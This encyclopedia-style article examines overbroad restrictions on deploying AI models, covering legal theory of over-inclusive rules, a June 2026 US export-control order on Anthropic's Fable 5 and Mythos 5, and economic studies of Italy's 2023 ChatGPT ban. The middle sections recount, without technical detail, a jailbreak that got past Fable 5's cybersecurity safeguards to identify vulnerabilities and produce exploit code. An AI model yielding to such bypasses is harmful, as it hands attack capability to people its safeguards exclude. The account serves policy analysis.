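# Overbroad restrictions on deploying advanced AI systems and how they are narrowed

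## What a deployment restriction is and when it is too broad

A deployment restriction is a binding limit on who may use an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or on where, when or for what purpose they may use it. Governments impose such limits when they fear that people will use a system to do serious harm, or when they think its maker is breaking the law by offering it. Italy's data-protection authority blocked the chatbot ChatGPT in 2023. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic. A restriction can easily stop far more use than is needed to address the danger, and officials, companies and courts may then spend weeks or years narrowing it.

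A government request can restrict deployment without being legally binding. Later in June 2026, another AI developer released its new models to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. For everyone outside that group, the request had much the same effect as a prohibition.

### Deployment and training

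Deployment means making an AI system available for use. It comes after training, in which the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through a computer program and adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until the program does useful things. The finished weights are a file that does nothing until someone runs it. A developer can deploy a system as a chat app, as a paid service that other companies' software sends requests to, as a download, or as a tool for its own staff.

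A limit on training can keep a dangerous ability from ever existing, but officials have to act before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. A limit on deployment comes later, when there is something to test. It also leaves the weights where they were. The developer can switch the model back on quickly, a thief can still steal it, and work on the next model can continue. And it may take a working tool away from people who have already built their jobs around it, which a limit on training does not. (If the developer has published the weights, a later limit cannot call the copies back.)

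Building a model and deploying it are harder to separate than this suggests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the June 2026 order covered the company's own foreign employees, so the order applied inside the laboratory as well as to customers.

Much of the argument about such limits concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. As more capable models are released, a rule for "frontier models" will cover different systems next year even if its wording stays the same.

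### Five dimensions of scope

The scope of a restriction is the set of cases it covers, defined by which system, users, uses and places it applies to and how long it lasts.

In a hypothetical case, an agency discovers that a model called Aster can write code that takes over a common make of water-treatment controller, the small computer that opens valves and doses chlorine. Fearing sabotage, the agency drafts an order that, for ninety days, bars anyone in the country who has not passed an identity check from using Aster to write code for industrial controllers. The agency could widen or narrow the draft along any one of its five dimensions without changing the other four.

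| Dimension | Narrower | The draft | Wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Only the version of Aster that can run the code it writes | Aster | Every model that codes as well as Aster |
| Users | Accounts that have already attempted an attack | People without an identity check | Everyone |
| Uses | Code for the one vulnerable make of controller | Code for industrial controllers | Any request at all |
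| Places | Districts that have the vulnerable controller | The whole country | The whole world |
| Duration | Two weeks, while the manufacturer repairs the controller | Ninety days | Until further notice |

Widening a restriction along one dimension can multiply the number of requests it stops. Suppose people in the country send Aster 100 million requests a day, a quarter of them from users without an identity check, and one request in a thousand concerns industrial controllers. If users without a check are as likely as others to ask about controllers, the draft stops 25,000 requests a day. Extending it to every user would stop 100,000. If the agency instead keeps the limit on users but drops the limit on uses to save itself trouble, the order would stop 25 million, a thousand times as many as the draft.

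A blanket limit covers a whole system or class of systems, whatever the user or use. A targeted limit covers only the users, uses or capabilities that cause the concern. An order can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. The Commerce Department's order was an export control, a legal requirement to hold a licence before sending or releasing a technology to foreign places or people. It named only two models but required a licence for "any destination worldwide" and "until further notice", according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

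### Why simple rules catch harmless cases

Legal theorists analysed the general problem of overbroad rules long before there were restrictions on AI systems. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) summarises the account from his book *Playing by the Rules*, in which a rule is a generalization that serves some background justification. For example, a minimum driving age serves the aim that only responsible people should drive. Judging each applicant's sense of responsibility would be slow and open to dispute, so legislators pick an age, such as sixteen, that goes along with responsibility often enough. The rule therefore excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds and allows some reckless adults to drive.

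The age rule is over-inclusive because it covers careful fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it misses reckless adults. An AI restriction is overbroad when it reaches many users or uses that do not pose the danger it is meant to prevent, and under-inclusive when it misses users, uses or systems that do. A restriction can be both, as the Aster draft is. It stops a hobbyist who is automating a greenhouse and never got round to the identity check, but not an engineer with a grudge who passed the check last year or a saboteur who uses a rival model.

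Under-inclusion can also get worse once people know where the limit is. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, imagines a ban on noise above 100 decibels after ten at night. A selfish reveller plays his stereo at 99 decibels, next to an open window six inches from a sleeping neighbour, and breaks no law. Others may also shift their behaviour to just inside the limit. The saboteur who moves to a rival model is likewise adjusting his behaviour to avoid a restriction.

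Could better drafting solve this? Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, works through the question with the American rule that grounded commercial pilots at sixty. He compares three versions:

1. Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft after a sixtieth birthday.
2. Nobody may fly one who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident.
3. Nobody may fly one whose combination of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on appears in a set of disqualifying tables.

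Diver judges each version on whether everyone reads the words the same way, whether people can apply the rule without much effort, and whether the results match the policy. The birthday rule does very well on the first two but badly on the third, because it grounds many safe pilots and may let some unsafe ones fly. The second version seems to match the policy perfectly, but people will disagree about what "unreasonable" means. The tables may sort pilots accurately but are tedious to use. Exceptions for fit sixty-year-olds only replace one difficulty with another, because someone then has to define "fit". According to Diver, when a rule is vaguer, the drafter makes fewer errors in specifying it but everyone else makes more in applying it.

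Louis Kaplow argued in an influential 1992 article on rules and standards that a sufficiently complex rule could in theory be as sensitive to facts as any open-ended standard, so misfit comes from simplicity, not from rules as such. Korobkin finds this misleading because drafters write rules in advance and will systematically foresee less than someone looking at the facts afterwards. For AI, Korobkin seems closer to right. An agency could list every industrial controller on the market in its Aster order and still be wrong within months, when a new version of the model gains some other capability. Korobkin similarly argues that a rule excusing manufacturers from fitting a safety device can be right one year and wrong the next, as technology improves and devices get cheaper.

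Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) gives two reasons for tolerating some over-inclusion, both of which Korobkin takes up. First, over-inclusion does little harm if the lawful conduct that the rule deters has little value to society. Korobkin's example is a ban on leaving any litter in a park, which covers harmless apple cores, but taking an apple core home is little trouble. Second, over-inclusion does little harm if people can easily avoid the rule's effect. The law may refuse to enforce certain spoken contracts, for example, but people can write them down. Neither reason applies well to a blanket limit on a general-purpose model. The model's harmless uses include a great deal of ordinary paid work, and a locked-out user can do nothing to satisfy the order, though switching to another company's model may reduce the harm.

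Schauer argues, as DeCew explains in a review of his book, that a rule is not defective just because it is over-inclusive, although each bad fit raises the question of whether to keep the rule as it is. His argument depends on what makes something a rule. If a restaurant has a sign reading "No dogs allowed" but the staff judge each dog on its merits, the sign is only advice. It becomes a rule when they turn dogs away because they are dogs, including some that would have behaved well. Schauer (1993), in *The Entrenchment of Generalizations*, calls a generalization that officials treat this way entrenched, and contrasts it with the looser generalizations of conversation. An official who waives an AI restriction every time it fits a case badly is likewise treating it as advice.

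The two kinds of error also look different when officials correct them. Schauer observes that letting a well-behaved guide dog past the sign looks like modest good sense, while stretching "dogs" to cover bears and pigs looks like an official claiming new power. He warns against relying too heavily on this contrast, since it depends on which errors one fears more. Still, it gives an agency in a hurry a reason to start with a broad restriction, because exempting people later will look generous, while adding people later will look like a power grab.

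### Breadth in wording and breadth in effect

A restriction that is fairly narrow on paper can be very broad in practice. The June 2026 order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic said in a statement the same day that the order's "net effect" was that the company had to disable both models for all its customers. Mondaq reports that Anthropic said it could not block only foreign persons at short notice.

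A company that must obey a limit needs a way to tell the people it covers from the people it does not. Without one, the company must either let some covered people through or shut out everyone who might be covered. Penalties push it toward the second option, and Lutnick's letter threatened both criminal and civil ones, according to Business Standard. Korobkin notes that cautious people who cannot tell exactly what the law prohibits will also avoid conduct that may be legal. Citing Ehrlich and Posner, he adds that criminal penalties may strengthen this effect because nobody can insure against them and they do more damage to a reputation. Korobkin is writing about vague laws, while Anthropic had a fairly clear rule but no quick way to apply it to each customer, but the incentive to over-comply is the same.

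Vague wording can also make a restriction too broad in practice. An order against "unreasonably dangerous uses" of a model would fit its purpose as written, but a nervous developer might still block a large share of chemistry questions. How much developers would over-comply is uncertain. Korobkin points to experiments in which people read ambiguous facts in their own favour, which suggests that some developers would persuade themselves that their own product is fine and so over-comply less than caution alone predicts.

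A restriction can also be narrower in practice than on paper, because people break rules. *Rule Porousness and the Design of Legal Directives* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2008) argues that violations follow patterns. It compares a rule to a wall around a city. The people who get over it are those who most want to be inside and those who climb best. Sometimes this serves the rule's purpose, since a wall meant to reduce the burden on hospitals will mostly let in climbers who tend to be healthy. But the pattern of violations can also undermine a rule, as when witnesses are too frightened to testify against violent gangs and the most dangerous criminals can break the law with the most confidence.

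The second pattern is the worrying one for AI. If a country blocks a chatbot by checking each user's apparent location, people who know how to disguise their location will still get in, and so will people motivated enough to learn. Most of them may be harmless, such as students who want help with essays. But a determined attacker is more likely to get in than a casual user, so the block can end up restricting harmless users more than the people it was meant to stop.

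### Too broad for what?

Whether a restriction is overbroad depends on what it is for. Diver's age limit for pilots fits poorly because he assumes that pilots should retire once the expected cost of their accidents exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. If the aim were instead to open up jobs for younger pilots, the same age limit would fit rather well.

Anthropic believed the government issued the June 2026 order because of a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity tasks, and someone had apparently found a way past the block. If the order was meant to stop hackers from using that technique, it looks badly overbroad. Business Standard reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate and objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions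 of people over "a narrow potential jailbreak". The order also looks under-inclusive as worded, because the technique would work just as well for an American criminal.

If the purpose was instead to keep the models away from foreign military intelligence services, the concern behind the laws that Lutnick cited, sorting people by nationality makes more sense. A supporter could add that no agency can tell which foreign customer is a front for a spy service, so only a limit on all of them would work. The order still shuts out a nurse in Lisbon, but the supporter would see that as unavoidable, just as an age limit excludes a careful fifteen-year-old.

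Whether a restriction seems too broad also depends on how generally its purpose is stated. Schauer points out that the justification behind a rule serves a deeper justification of its own. Stopping one jailbreak serves the protection of computer networks, which serves national security. Nearly any limit on a whole model will seem excessive if the purpose is to stop the jailbreak, but can seem to fit if the purpose is national security. People who disagree about an order may therefore be judging it against different purposes. They may also agree on the purpose and disagree about the facts, such as how many users are dangerous or how much damage one of them could do. And someone can accept that an order is overbroad and still defend it, if missing a single attacker would be bad enough.

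Judging whether a restriction is too broad requires a purpose that people can inspect. Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and Anthropic complained in its statement that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic therefore had to guess the order's purpose to judge the order against it.

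## How an order about foreign users shut out everyone

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, and both were unavailable by Friday night. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards to keep ordinary users from using the model's hacking skills. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, such as finding flaws in software before attackers do. Anyone who got past Fable 5's safeguards might therefore reach something like Mythos 5.

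The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Anthropic said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities at once. But according to the model's launch documents, cited in the newsletter thezvi, the British institute had achieved a substantial jailbreak and reported progress toward a universal one.

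Accounts differ on whether the US government approved the release. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had approved it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites another source close to the company, who said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government had not objected.

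### The Amazon report and the ultimatum

On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn him that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to break in. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to hurt the company. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, cite a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said Jassy was responding to the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

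Senior officials met on Friday morning and then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An Anthropic source said that at 1 pm Eastern time the government gave the company ninety minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" and would not elaborate. Amodei joined three calls that day with officials including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. He argued that they had misunderstood the finding, and he did not withdraw the models. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

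### What the letter required

Export lawyers call this kind of document an "is informed" letter. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally controls exports through published rules, but it can also write privately to one company to tell it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public comment period. BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

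The letter's central sentence, which appears in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence for any export of either model, including any "deemed export". Under American export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. The licence requirement could therefore apply to Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

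Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other comes from BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, which lets the agency require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will help military intelligence in certain countries. The regulation lists agencies in ten of these countries, including Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. BIS reviews applications under this regulation with a presumption of denial, so applicants should expect a refusal.

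The letter gave no facts to show such a risk, and it applied far beyond the ten countries, so a bank in Toronto needed the same permission as a front company for Russian military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown says the public record provides a factual basis for the concern about foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do, but that a worldwide licence requirement on this ground has no precedent.

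### Who counted as foreign

News reports disagree about whether the order covered US permanent residents (green card holders). Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, wrote that the government had told Anthropic to allow access only to US citizens. If so, a German engineer with a green card who had lived in Seattle for twenty years would have lost access. Anthropic's statement used the phrase "foreign national", which most readers would also take to include that engineer.

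The letter applied to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", and "foreign person" is a defined term in export law. The statute, which CustomsMobile reproduces, excludes citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain other protected people from the definition. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide to export rules, includes refugees and people with asylum among those protected. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reads the published letter the same way. Under the letter's terms, the engineer in Seattle could therefore keep using Fable 5. The confusion probably arose because people who work with export controls often use "foreign national" and "foreign person" as synonyms, as the Boston College guide notes.

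The order covered people in the United States on work visas, whether they worked for Anthropic or one of its customers, and companies not incorporated or organised in the United States. Because the licence requirement applied to "any destination worldwide" as well as to foreign persons, it seems on its face to have also covered American citizens using the app abroad. To comply exactly, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's location and immigration status. Requiring an American passport would have wrongly excluded green-card holders.

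### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An online account usually has an email address and perhaps a payment card, but neither shows the owner's citizenship. An IP address gives a rough location, and users can fake it.

Many requests come from software rather than from a person with an account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that companies build such models into internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents, which send requests on behalf of whoever is using them. Anthropic may know that a request came from an insurance company in Ohio without knowing that the employee who typed it is a Brazilian on a work visa. The insurer's software may not track this either.

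An imperfect nationality check would not have protected Anthropic. Suppose it had cut off everyone abroad and then screened ten million users in the United States, of whom 5% were foreign persons. A check that caught 99% of those 500,000 people would still have let 5,000 through, and each could have counted as an unlicensed export. Wrongly admitting a foreigner risked the criminal penalties in Lutnick's letter, which were far worse than the annoyance of an American customer who was wrongly blocked.

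With a month's warning, Anthropic might have asked its business customers to certify their staff and kept part of the service running. But the order took effect immediately, so the company would have been in breach while it built the check. Albergotti writes that the company "chose" to remove the models completely, which is true in the sense that nobody ordered it to cut off Americans. For the public product, though, it is hard to see what else a cautious lawyer could have advised that evening. The case for cutting off the few organisations using Mythos 5 is less clear, since Anthropic knew who they were, but they presumably had foreign employees too. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for the company.

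Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans and foreigners alike, and used export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. There is decent evidence for this. The demand at 1 pm was to take the models down altogether, with no mention of foreigners. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official also said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems. An American hacker could threaten those systems as easily as a foreign one. If Transformer is right, officials meant to shut out American users too, and the order was a blanket limit written as a nationality rule. Whether it was overbroad then depends on whether the danger justified withdrawing the whole model.

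### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case in a post that thezvi reproduces. He wrote that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, people who should not have Mythos's abilities get them. He found it hard to understand how Anthropic could call a jailbreak of such a system minor after telling the world that Mythos was dangerous and asking for regulation. In his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration acted reluctantly. Sacks added that the administration wanted Fable back in general release as soon as Anthropic repaired the safeguards.

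Other officials gave similar accounts anonymously. One told Cai and Haslett that the White House had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof". A senior official described export controls as a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

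In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to an overseas organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without any such threat. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that suspicions about a China-linked group were part of the reason for the June order. Anthropic's spokesperson said officials never raised Chinese access in the conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. Both accounts could be true, in which case Anthropic spent Friday arguing about the jailbreak while officials were acting partly on suspicions about Chinese access.

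Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to honour an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump had signed on 2 June. That complaint is less credible, because the order set up a voluntary process for testing new models, and the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) observes that the government could not have started the testing by 12 June.

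Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities, all of them already known and all within reach of other public models without any bypass. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so developers should try to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult and to catch the people who use them. The company kept customers' data for thirty days for this purpose. It also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

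On 30 June Anthropic reported that, in its own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, though all three are less capable than Fable 5. Every model it tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities. Anthropic's statement on 12 June had not mentioned that code. The results strongly support the claim that the Amazon researchers could have got the same help without Fable 5. They also suggest that withdrawing the model did little to stop attackers from getting that kind of help.

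The tests resolve only part of the government's concern, because a way around the safeguards is a problem even if it has yielded nothing dangerous so far. Officials feared that the method would unlock the rest of Mythos, and they described it as giving users Mythos-level capabilities, according to Gold in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Anthropic replied that the method had only worked on probably harmless requests that Fable 5 blocks as a precaution, and had not come close to unlocking the dangerous capabilities.

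The better evidence on this point supports Anthropic. Researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards in place on 12 June and, by the company's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the department does such assessments at the same centre, but its account of the hearing includes no findings from any assessment.

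Still, officials had to decide on Friday with less information than anyone had on 30 June. A credible company had warned them, and they did not trust the developer. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who thinks the argument about Mythos's exact abilities misses the point, because if this model is not powerful enough to justify drastic action, the next one or the one after will be. That is a good argument for having a way to stop a release, but a much weaker one for this order, since Anthropic had told officials during the calls that other models could do the same things, and a few days of testing could have shown whether that was true.

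Some people suspected that the real motive was revenge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Sacks denied any connection, but Rozenshtein recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls.

### Reactions at home and abroad

By Sunday, 14 June, more than eighty cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. The National later reported at least a hundred signatories. Their opposition deserves some weight because their job is to stop hackers, although they also had the most to lose from a ban on a tool that finds security flaws.

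Several critics of the order normally favour strict controls or support the administration. Jimmy Goodrich, a senior fellow at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, called the order "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who had backed the administration's light approach to AI, wrote that the administration was centralising control over advanced computing. In an 18 June letter to the Commerce Department, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress described the worldwide licence requirement as a significant new use of export powers that raised questions for the whole American AI industry.

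The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports. It presumably meant discrimination between American and European customers. Goodrich, by contrast, complained that the order treated allies and adversaries alike. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whom thezvi quotes, thought Europe could do little except bargain for whatever access it could get.

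### Why the order came out so broad

Some of the causes are specific to June 2026. Sources told Axios that haste and a clash of personalities led the government to use a broad measure instead of a precise one. Other causes could produce the same result with a different model and a company on good terms with the White House.

Officials used export controls, which were designed for another purpose. These controls regulate goods, software and technical information that cross borders, as Reddie explains, while Fable 5 stayed on its servers and sent out answers. Whether sending answers abroad counts as an export became a matter for the courts. Export law sorts transactions mainly by what is going where and to whom, but the danger officials described depended on what a user asked the model to do. An agency that uses a power based on nationality will end up sorting people by nationality, even if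 that is a poor way to predict who is a hacker.

The law only partly explains the order's breadth. The military-intelligence regulation lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports", so Lutnick could have restricted only China, Russia and the other listed countries. But Anthropic already prohibited access from China, and Axios reports that it was already keeping the models from foreign adversaries, so a narrower order would have changed little. Officials who doubted those barriers had a reason to write a broader one.

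The order also depended on a distinction that the provider could not enforce. Drafters tend to ask whether a category is clear in law, and "foreign person" is very clear, but Anthropic could not tell from its data which customers were foreign persons. An order like this ends up covering the smallest group that includes its targets and that the provider can separate out, which in June was all of its customers.

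The lack of notice and of review inside the government made this worse. Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. A State Department reviewer might have asked about the Canadians. The government could also have ordered the suspension for a week while it worked out whom to let back in, instead of leaving it in force "until further notice". That option weakens the usual defence of secrecy and speed here, though it is fair to argue that a warning gives attackers time to use the hole before it closes.

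Finally, the government had published no threshold for how capable a model, or how serious a jailbreak, had to be before it would step in. Without one, the department had no description of the dangerous ability that it could put in the order, so it named both models in their entirety. Anthropic also could not know what would satisfy the government. thezvi points out that the company could meet a demand to fix one particular jailbreak in days, but could never meet a demand to rule out every jailbreak of that kind. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control based on them, so that every developer would know the threshold. In June, developers had only an unnamed official's remark to Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration.

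## What blanket limits cost the economy

A blanket limit takes an AI system away from many people who were doing useful work with it. Economists have tried to measure the resulting losses, mostly by studying Italy's ban on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. Their estimates range from no loss of output to a loss of half, though closer examination does not support the higher figure.

### How losing a system reduces output

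A small travel agency in Bologna might use a chatbot to draft answers to customers' emails. If the chatbot disappears on a Friday night, emails pile up on Monday, because the employee who used to write the answers was given other work months ago. Chandrakant Agrawal, who runs the software company AppSquadz, says in NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* that firms in this position lose entire business processes, not just an AI feature.

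The agency can move to another system, but a different model may respond differently to the same instructions, so someone has to rewrite them and check the results. Forrester's *Total Recall*, a research firm's analysis of the June 2026 shutdown, advises companies to test a fallback model before they need one and warns that software able to switch between models takes extra engineering. Companies that follow this advice pay for it whether or not another shutdown comes. Others may discover that they unknowingly depended on a model because a supplier had built it into a product.

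Even if the chatbot comes back after a month, the agency's owner may not build anything new around it, since officials could take it away again. This loss of new projects can outlast the ban and spread to firms that never used the banned system. In Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*, Ashish Tandon, founder of the security company Indusface, said the June shutdown broke the assumption that the best technology "stays available to anyone who licenses it". Some of the resulting caution is healthy, since a firm with a second supplier can also keep working through an ordinary outage.

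Blanket limits are probably hardest on small firms. A bank can hold contracts with several AI providers and employ engineers to move work between them, while a small travel agency may have one subscription and nobody who knows how to replace it.

Losing access to a system can also raise output, if people were wasting time on it or trusting its wrong answers. One of the Italian studies reports a similar effect.

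### Italy's ban as an experiment

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses the next day and restored access on 28 April, after adding age checks and new privacy options. The ban came as a surprise, and officials imposed it because of privacy concerns rather than economic conditions in Italy. The rest of the European Union kept access.

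Economists could compare the change in Italy with the change in neighbouring countries over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. If Italian programmers' output falls by 5% in a week when French programmers' output falls by 3%, the estimated effect of the ban is a drop of about two percentage points. This estimate is valid only if output in both countries would have changed by the same percentage without the ban.

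The main estimates of the ban's economic harm come from three teams. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) measured the work of programmers on GitHub, a website where people store code and work on it together. The same team replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed GitHub users for much longer, and *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied the stock market. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) used the ban to study how many reviews shoppers write.

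| Study | Sample | Compared with | Window | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Over 8,000 GitHub users in all | Austria and France | First two business days of the ban against the same weekdays a week earlier | Software releases down about 50% among users with an organisational affiliation, then recovery |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Over 36,000 GitHub users in all | Austria, France and Spain | 3–6 April against 27–30 March | No significant change in overall output, and a rise among less experienced users |
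| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 GitHub users in all | France and Portugal | Sixteen weeks, 4 February to 26 May | Output down 6.4% during the ban, and 15.2% among novices |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | 228 Italian listed firms | 228 similar firms elsewhere in the EU and in the UK | 31 March to 28 April | Shares of more exposed firms did about 9% worse |

### Programmers' output

According to the first version's abstract, Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days. The figure refers to releases, which are finished versions of a program packaged for others to download. On an average day, about 2.4% of the users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile published a release, and the ban cut that chance by 1.2 percentage points in Italy.

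Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in the same users' total activity or in the amount of code they submitted, and no effect on any measure among users without an affiliation. Over the next three business days, they no longer found an effect on releases. They thought people had probably spent Monday and Tuesday finding ways around the ban. If so, some of the missing releases may have come out later in the week, and the delay would have caused almost no economic loss.

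In the 2024 version, Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether each user did anything productive on a given day, such as proposing a change to a program. The ban made no significant difference to this across all Italian users, but they became less likely to close "issues", which are reported bugs or pending tasks. The daily chance of closing one fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%, roughly a third.

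Users with accounts from 2017 or later, whom the study classed as less experienced, became about 10% more likely to do something productive in the two business days after the ban. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect shrank over the following days.

One possible reason beginners did better without ChatGPT is that its advice was often wrong. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite an experiment in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and people missed the errors 39% of the time. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction. Either way, the ChatGPT of early 2023 was far worse at programming than the models of 2026, so the beginners' improvement is a poor guide to what beginners would lose today.

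Bonabi and colleagues counted the projects each person started, the code updates they made and the changes they proposed to other people's projects. This total fell by 6.4% in Italy during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Italian users averaged about six such actions a week, so each did about one and a half fewer, on average, over the four weeks. The loss was concentrated among novices, defined as the quarter of users with the newest accounts, and more experienced users showed no significant change.

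The team also studied learning and collaboration, with weaker results. Italian users took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, but the estimate is only borderline significant. Discussion and review of other people's code did not change during the ban, but rose 9.6% above its earlier level after the ban ended. Bonabi and colleagues credit the return of ChatGPT, but that does not easily explain a rise above the earlier level, because these users also had ChatGPT before the ban.

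The two teams disagree about how the ban affected the average programmer, and even more about how it affected beginners. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to see a ban's effects, since people write software in cycles of design, testing and feedback. Their own weekly estimates weaken that explanation. The drop was largest in the first week, at about 8%, and had almost disappeared by the third before growing again in the fourth. The first week includes the four days in which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall loss.

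The choice of measure may explain part of the gap. A yes-or-no measure of whether a programmer did anything productive that day misses the loss when someone makes two updates instead of five. But Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly the same pattern when they count actions, and a different way of counting is unlikely to turn a 15% loss among beginners into a gain. The teams also chose different comparison countries and defined beginners differently. These differences don't fully resolve the disagreement, but the sixteen-week study probably deserves more weight because it has more data and because the loss disappeared when access returned, as one would expect if the ban had caused it.

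A loss of about 6% is easier to reconcile with the larger gains reported from AI tools if only some people used the tool. *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), puts the productivity gain at 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments, with generally lower figures from natural experiments such as the Italian ban. If a quarter of programmers use a chatbot that raises their output by 25%, taking it away lowers the output of the whole group by about 6%. If all of them use it, the loss is 20%.

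### Share prices and analysts

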